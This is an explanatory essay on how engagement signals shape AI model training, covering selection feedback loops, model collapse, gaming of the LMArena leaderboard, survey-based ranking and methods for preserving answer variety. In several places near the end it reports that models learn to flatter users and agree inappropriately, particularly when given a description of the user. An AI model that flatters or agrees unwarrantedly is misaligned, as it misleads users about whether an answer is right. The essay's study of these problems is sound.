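Visokay and colleagues provide strong evidence that model output returns to the pool from which developers take training text, but little evidence that engagement determines which output returns. The owner of a roofing company, for example, may have picked the best of several drafts for its website, but no crowd selected the text before it entered the crawl.

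Developers also filter the crawl before training, which could raise or lower the share of AI text. Li and colleagues' DataComp-LM filter was trained partly on synthetic chatbot data as examples of good text, so it may well favour pages that chatbots wrote. To illustrate with invented rates, a filter that kept 20% of pages with AI text and 8% of the others would raise the share of pages with AI text from 24% to 44%. Reversing the rates would lower it to 11%.

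In at least one case, outputs that users picked have become training data. Ferbach and colleagues note that JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only Midjourney pictures that users had chosen to enlarge.

### Retraining on what people select

Ferbach and colleagues prove what happens when developers repeat this process many times. Their main result assumes that:

- A model produces K outputs and somebody picks one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward.
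- Everyone who picks has the same preferences, and these never change.
- Rewards have an upper limit, r*, and the first model sometimes produces outputs close to it.
- Each new model learns only from the picked outputs, and reproduces their distribution exactly.

In each round, the average of e^r then rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

The variance is zero only when every output has the same reward, so the average reward keeps rising until that happens. If the first model gives some probability to the best possible outputs, the process converges on those outputs in their original proportions, so two styles tied for the highest reward would both survive.

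The three answer styles used earlier to illustrate one round of selection show how fast this can go. Plain, warm and dissenting answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and earn a thumbs-up 10%, 14% and 6% of the time. If the developers train each new model only on approved answers from the last one, then

share after t rounds ∝ starting share × (approval rate)^t

This is the case where K is very large and r is the logarithm of the approval rate. Warm answers make up 51% of the output after two rounds and 76% after five. After ten rounds, 94.5% of answers are warm, 5.4% are plain and 0.013%, or about one in 7,600, are dissenting. The average approval rate has risen only from 10.4% to 13.8%. If users chose between just two answers at a time, the warm share would rise more slowly, to about 35% instead of 40% after the first round, but the final mix would be the same.

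Adding real data in every round prevents this ending. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still rises above its starting level, while the KL divergence from the original data stays within a fixed limit if the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options in each choice (less than a quarter for a choice among four). The example shows that real data can also help when selected outputs make up a larger share.

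| Training data in each round | Plain | Warm | Dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly approved answers only | 5.4% | 94.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% original data, 90% newly approved answers | 19.3% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| All earlier data plus an equal-sized new batch each round | 41.6% | 50.9% | 7.5% |
| 50% original data, 50% newly approved answers | 45.6% | 40.7% | 13.7% |

The figures are for ten rounds. Even 10% original data keeps dissenting answers from disappearing, because it supplies them again in every round, but they still become much rarer. In the third row, the original data shrinks as a share of the total, so the narrowing would continue, though more and more slowly.

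Ferbach and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with an image classifier in place of people. When they rewarded pictures classified as aeroplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. When they instead rewarded pictures classified with high confidence, whatever the object, the mix of objects still became steadily less even, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some kinds than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the ten kinds roughly equally common.

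#### If users' tastes change too

People may come to like what models give them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the theory by letting preferences drift towards the model's average output. Without real data in training, any output can then become dominant if it starts out common enough and close enough to users' tastes. In the example, plain answers might win because people had got used to them, even though warm answers started with a higher approval rate.

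With enough real data, training reaches the same outcome from any starting point. But Wei and colleagues can guarantee this only when selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, because their bound on how much one round can amplify differences is loose. They tested the theory on image models and GPT-2, using simulated preferences, and did not measure whether real users' tastes drift this way.

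Real data also gives less protection against people who manipulate the votes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data brought the outputs closer to the mix found in real data but did not protect the model from malicious selection.

### Model collapse needs no selection

Models can also lose variety without any selection if each one learns from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later the outputs converge on a few common kinds.

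The main cause is that a finite sample leaves things out. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a fair die ten times, never getting a 2, and then reweighting the die to match the results. The chance of ten rolls without a 2 is about 16%, and the new die can never roll one. If an idea appears in one answer in a million and the next model learns from 100,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains it. Errors in fitting the data the model does have can add to this loss.

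Selection removes unpopular answers even from an infinite sample, while sampling error removes rare ones, including those everyone likes. If developers repeatedly retrained a model on small random samples of the three answer styles, one style would eventually take over by luck. The dissenting style would have a 20% chance of being that style, equal to its original share. Under selection, its chance is practically zero unless the samples are tiny.

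Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse by fine-tuning a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuning each later model on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity on real text (lower is better) started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have made the text more typical than ordinary sampling would have.

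#### Replacing data or adding to it

New text on the web usually adds to old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this matters a lot. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, the error on held-out stories kept rising. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

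They explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the total is 100 times the first generation's. If the data accumulates, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much as the first, because its mistakes are diluted in a larger dataset. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, generation i adds 1/i as much, and the total is about 5.2 times the first generation's after 100 generations and still rising, so a larger dataset alone is not enough to limit the error.

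These were small models, with at most 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) counters that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025), a paper about what the term means, replies that proving that some share of real data prevents collapse does not show that collapse is inevitable without it. The disagreement is partly over definitions. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit. *Strong Model Collapse* compares the model with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, so a model whose error stays within the limit can still fail this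 test.

Keeping all earlier data works better against sampling error than against selection. In the table of answer styles, it greatly slowed the loss of dissenting answers, but their share still fell from 20% to 7.5%.

#### What this could mean for the web

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter most. Suppose that people write in a certain style 20% of the time, whatever models do. Models supply a share s of the text on the web, and each model uses the style k times as often as it appears in its training text. If developers train on all of it, the style's share of the web settles at

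20% × (1 − s) / (1 − sk)

With s at 24% and k at 1.5, the result is about 24%, a small change. With s at 50%, it is 40%. The style keeps spreading until it can't become any more common only if sk reaches 1, which would take an AI share of two thirds when k is 1.5. Engagement could raise k by making models exaggerate popular styles, but the studies of AI text on the web don't measure k. The calculation leaves out people who pick up the style from models, as the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment seem to have done with GPT-4's ideas.

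### A loop in practice: public voting on chatbots

Nie and colleagues' repeated updates to Meta's AI characters formed a feedback loop inside one company. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has a more public one. Companies can use visitors' votes to choose or train their next models, then submit those models to the site for more votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

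#### Luck in private testing

If a company publishes its highest-scoring version, the score will be partly luck, but it's hard to say how much. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they can't both describe the same situation.

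LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. On the usual scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the site, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, but a company exploits such random differences when it picks the highest score. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Those margins also overlap slightly, but nine other models ranked between the two versions, so even modest gains can move a model several places.

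#### Training for the voters

Companies can also train their models on data from the site. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
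|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge slipped slightly. LMArena points out that no people voted in this test, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the site. The model may have improved by learning to answer the site's common questions, rather than through flattery or style. Visitors often ask the same things, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues infer from the incentives that companies probably already use the data to improve their rankings, but they have not documented it.

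The Llama 4 entry that Meta tuned for LMArena's voters is clearer evidence of such adaptation. LMArena said Meta should have been more open about the customisation (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". The Decoder reported that the entry fell from second place to fifth when the site adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The version Meta released came 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions, and the entry's gushing tone may explain more.

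LMArena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score will be marked as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. It says every company may test privately, and that helping companies find their best model is good. Willison replies that letting companies test dozens of versions and publish only the best score encourages them to game the system, and that LMArena has not answered this point.

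LMArena is right if the version voters prefer also serves people best. New votes can't show whether it does, because they come from people with much the same tastes. It's also unclear how much the site has made chatbots more alike, because Singh and colleagues measured the models' scores, not the variety of their answers.

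## Which ways of using engagement signals do less damage?

Engagement signals fail in several ways, and fixing one often leaves the others in place. For example, correcting click data for an item's position in a list still counts an impulsive click as evidence of a considered preference. Most of the large experiments were run on social media feeds, so their results may not carry over fully to chatbots.

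### Correcting for exposure

If developers know how likely people were to see an item, they can divide its click rate by that probability to find the share of viewers it appealed to. In the earlier search example, this gives 20% for the first result (18% ÷ 90%) and 50% for the sixth (10% ÷ 20%). To estimate how often people see each position, a search engine can shuffle its results for a small share of users, so that differences in clicks between positions can't come from the results themselves.

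The correction is noisy for items that few people see. If ten out of 1,000 users see a result and five of them click, the estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. For the first result, the margin is under 3 percentage points. Weighting also can't help with an item nobody saw. Shuffling gives some users worse results.

Developers can weight reactions to a chatbot in the same way. In the made-up example where affectionate conversations supplied 5% of messages but about half of all hearts, a heart from any other conversation would count about 20 times as much as a heart from an affectionate one. Affectionate conversations would then carry about 5% of the total weight, the same as their share of messages. This would remove the advantage they get from attracting more hearts, but it would also hide any real difference in quality between the two kinds of conversation.

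In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta applied a related correction to a survey about videos in a social media feed. The survey appeared at random positions, whether the user had watched, liked or skipped the video. The researchers then gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, based on age, region, activity and time on the platform. They could not correct for traits Meta doesn't record, such as being easily pleased.

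A simpler method is to compare only items that people saw under the same conditions, as when a user picks one of two replies on the same screen. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of exposure, but it does require a record of every option shown, including the ones the user rejected.

### Asking people what they value

Surveys and quality ratings address a different problem, which is that people's momentary reactions may not match their considered preferences. The fullest review of how platforms use them is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time.

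Hardly any posts get a survey answer, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both are normally distributed, using the predictions to pick the best of several posts gives only a fifth of the improvement that using the real answers would. The wording of the survey also matters, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and several participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale.

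Even a weak prediction can help when a platform applies it to billions of choices. In a 15-day test on Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger test, with over 10 million users. When the company's old rules classified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48% of the time. Meta trained a model on survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

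This is good evidence that surveying people can improve a feed without reducing engagement. But Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question it then used to judge the model, so the test could not reveal a flaw in the question. The test also offers little guidance on what a company should do when surveys and engagement conflict.

Platforms can also rate the content itself. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this without the platforms' cooperation. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. Some of these rankings promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one added news from credible sources. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

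On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a statistically significant but tiny effect. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. People also reported slightly worse experiences (0.04 standard deviations). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without clearly worsening users' experience, whereas adding news made the experience worse. A quality rating can therefore serve a social goal without users particularly enjoying the result, so it doesn't directly measure their considered preferences either.

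In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants built news feeds for imagined people based on their stated values. The study found that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. However, choosing news for an imagined person is easier than sticking to one's own good intentions.

Users' later judgement of a chatbot's advice may be more useful than their immediate reaction. A company could ask them a week later whether the advice on a quarrel or a job application had helped. Fewer people would answer, and something other than the advice may have decided the outcome. The question should be about a particular conversation, because Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom have a measurable effect on people's satisfaction with a whole platform.

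### Is long-term retention a better target?

Short experiments can mislead companies about how a change affects engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test in which some users had a feed with fewer quality measures, including fewer against clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months. A typical launch test lasts one or two weeks, so either company could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from one.

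Retention is a better signal than clicks because it gives people time to become bored or disappointed. But it still measures behavior, and people may return out of habit or loneliness. It also takes months to measure, and many other things change in the meantime.

Bakhshi and colleagues tried to avoid the delay by asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day return better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did, especially for people who rarely use the platform. In a 14-day A/B test, ranking with predicted answers improved engagement, retention and content quality. But next-day return is a short-term measure, and someone could truthfully answer "very likely" about a feed they wish they could give up. Asking people whether they intend to return predicts engagement better, but ranking on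 their answers still selects for engagement.

Long-term retention therefore seems to be a slower but better engagement signal. It can show that a product has disappointed people, but not whether they return because the product is useful or because it is hard to leave. To find that out, a company has to ask users whether they are glad they came back.

### Using engagement as a check instead of a reward

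Survey answers can become a target as well, once developers train a model to maximise them. One way to limit over-optimisation is to choose a goal other than engagement and only require that engagement doesn't fall too far. Suppose a company has three candidate models:

| Candidate | Engagement | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10% | −3 points |
| B | +1% | +4 points |
| C | −8% | +6 points |

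A company that maximises engagement releases model A, while one that maximises the experts' rating and accepts at most a 2% loss of engagement releases model B. The second company should also investigate A's 10% rise in engagement before using anything from that model, since a sudden jump may be a sign of flattery.

The failure of version 12 of Meta's AI characters is indirect evidence for this approach, because a fall in users' engagement exposed the reward model's error. Engagement could reveal the error because the developers had not trained mainly on it. If they had used it as the reward, they would have needed another measure to catch the error.

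That other measure must come from a different source so that it doesn't share the reward's biases. It also becomes less reliable the more a company uses it to choose models. If a company tests 30 equally good models and releases the one with the highest rating, the winner's rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. The company should test the winner again on new users, and keep at least one measure that it never uses to choose models. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms also keep some users on the old version for 6 to 12 months, which can reveal slow damage that a launch test would miss.

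All this costs money and reduces engagement somewhat. A company whose income depends on engagement may be tempted to relax the limit, so the remedy depends on the company's incentives as well as on statistics.

### Keeping rare good answers

Better measurement doesn't prevent the loss of variety that comes from always choosing the highest score. Direct preference optimisation usually trains a model on pairs that contrast the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the score as a threshold. From the replies that score well enough, it picks the one most unlike the others or least probable under the model, and contrasts it with the most common of the low-scoring replies.

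A setting called ρ determines which scores count as "well enough". If scores range from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%, replies scoring at least 8 are good and those scoring at most 4 are bad. A rare reply that scores 8.1 can then be chosen over a common one that scores 10. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as the usual one.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked to invent a character's name, city and job. After standard training that continually used the model's latest replies, only 8.5% of these details were distinct. With the new method, 54.1% were distinct, with no loss of quality. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference between these two figures in percentage points.

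In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The new method, with ρ at 30%, gave 74.6% more variety than standard training, and the quality score fell by 6.4%. The researchers then had the original Llama model write stories from these words. The table shows the number of distinct words across 16 stories with the same title.

| Source of the five words | Distinct words | Quality score |
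|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| Standard training | 708 | 0.164 |
| New method, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| New method, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| New method, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Variety increases much less for whole stories, by 15% over standard training when ρ is 30%. The quality scores also come from the reward model that helped select the word lists for training, so they are not an independent check. A threshold protects only answers that do fairly well on average. In the example of plain, warm and dissenting answers, the dissenting ones earned the fewest thumbs-ups, so this method would never choose them either.

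#### Asking for several answers

Users can also get more variety from a model without retraining it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for, for example, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a varied set. The method works around the model's typicality bias without removing it.

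In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. On poems, the model after preference training kept about two thirds of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 24% with ordinary prompts.

| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
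| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, but adding the probabilities produced nearly all of it for stories. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that a model gave a more varied set of answers when asked for as many as possible at once than when asked for one or two at a time.

The basic version of the method also lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking larger models to reason first improved both quality and variety. Somebody still has to read five answers or choose among them. If a company showed only the answer predicted to get the most hearts, it would lose much of the variety it had just gained.

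Another option is to use several models and choose one for each request. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models, scoring each on the combined quality of its distinct answers as a share of the best possible total. The best single model scored 23.8% on a set of real user requests. Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight would have scored 33.0%, but a system trained to choose in advance scored 26.3%.

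### Learning what different people want

None of these methods shows which people want which answers. To learn this, developers need people to choose between answers that really differ. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about replies that were written to reflect different values in response to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within every country. But the replies of 21 language models to the same requests in English leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

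Preference data can't correct this if the options are all alike. When the researchers sampled four replies from one model, only 15% of the sets included a reply with traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values. Training on ordinary samples left the models' win rates against the original models near 50%, even when the samples came from 21 models. Training on the varied replies raised the win rates to about 70–90%. GPT-4o both chose the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences but doesn't show that users would be happier.

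The researchers used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. It records which person made each choice, so developers can model individuals or groups instead of averaging everyone's choices. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, which makes such data expensive. A chatbot company could collect similar data by occasionally offering users two replies that take different approaches, although some users would see replies they dislike.

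#### How well does a person's history predict engagement?

*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of six interactive stories. At each turn, players typically chose among four ways to continue, and the researchers logged all the options. They tested how well different methods predicted later choices. The "history model" in the table is a simple recommender that learns from which players chose which options.

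| Method | All players | Played one game | Played two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.4% | 25.4% | 24.9% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% | 35.2% | 37.8% |
| History model | 37.7% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2% | – | – |

The simple model did better than GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest language models, but it beat always guessing the most popular option by only 1.3 percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. For people who had played several games, where a personal history should help most, it did worse than guessing the most popular option. History from the same game was much more useful than history from other games (38.9% against 29.1%), so what people enjoy seems to depend heavily on the situation.

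The players were all in a Microsoft programme for testing Xbox features, and they were choosing entertainment. Still, these results suggest that personal tastes are real but hard to predict, and that a capable language model doesn't automatically learn them from a list of past choices.

### What personalisation restores and what it narrows

In the earlier example, a single model that always answers directly suits only the 60% of users who want that. A personalised model could also suit the 40% who want caveats, which would keep both styles in use. But it does better than the single model only if it guesses users' preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, and *Rushes* shows that this kind of advantage can be hard to get.

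Even if the guesses were perfect, each user would see only one style, so variety would return across users but disappear for each person. This may be harmless for the length of a recipe but not for political arguments. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides causal evidence from a controlled experiment that combining engagement rewards with personalisation increases polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Chatbots have a related problem. The models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately more often when they had a description of the user.

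A sensible compromise is to adapt length, tone and level of detail to the user, but not the judgement of whether the user is right. Companies can also include an occasional reply from outside a user's usual preferences, which loses some immediate approval but shows whether those preferences have changed. Leaving everything to user settings would probably achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes. Only 0.72% of people turned it on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was the default.

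Another way to handle different tastes is to favour content that appeals to people who usually disagree. Twitter used this rule to choose which user-written corrections to display, and its researchers found that the chosen ones were more helpful and better at correcting false claims. The rule suits facts that everyone needs to agree on, but for stories or advice it would remove whatever only one group values, which is the problem personalisation is meant to solve.

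### Should developers drop engagement signals altogether?

The case for dropping engagement signals is fairly strong. Users often can't tell whether an answer is right, some reward flattery, and a model can learn to recognise those users. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, safety training and filters did not reliably prevent this. Developers also have alternatives. MiniMax has annotators stand in for users, and GitHub has an AI grader apply written criteria.

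But these are proxies too. Paid raters tend to prefer familiar text, and the experiments behind Community Alignment show that even carefully collected choices miss common preferences when the options are too similar. Written principles can accidentally reward unwarranted agreement, and a few people at one company usually write them. The Olmo models lost most of their variety without any reactions from live users, so dropping engagement signals would not by itself restore it.

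A company with no evidence from users would also find it harder to notice that its annotators or principles were wrong. This is a reason to keep observing engagement, but not to reward a model for it. Engagement deserves more weight in training when users can check whether a response is good. A programmer who keeps code for a month has probably tested it, whereas someone who gives a heart to advice about their marriage does not yet know whether it was good.
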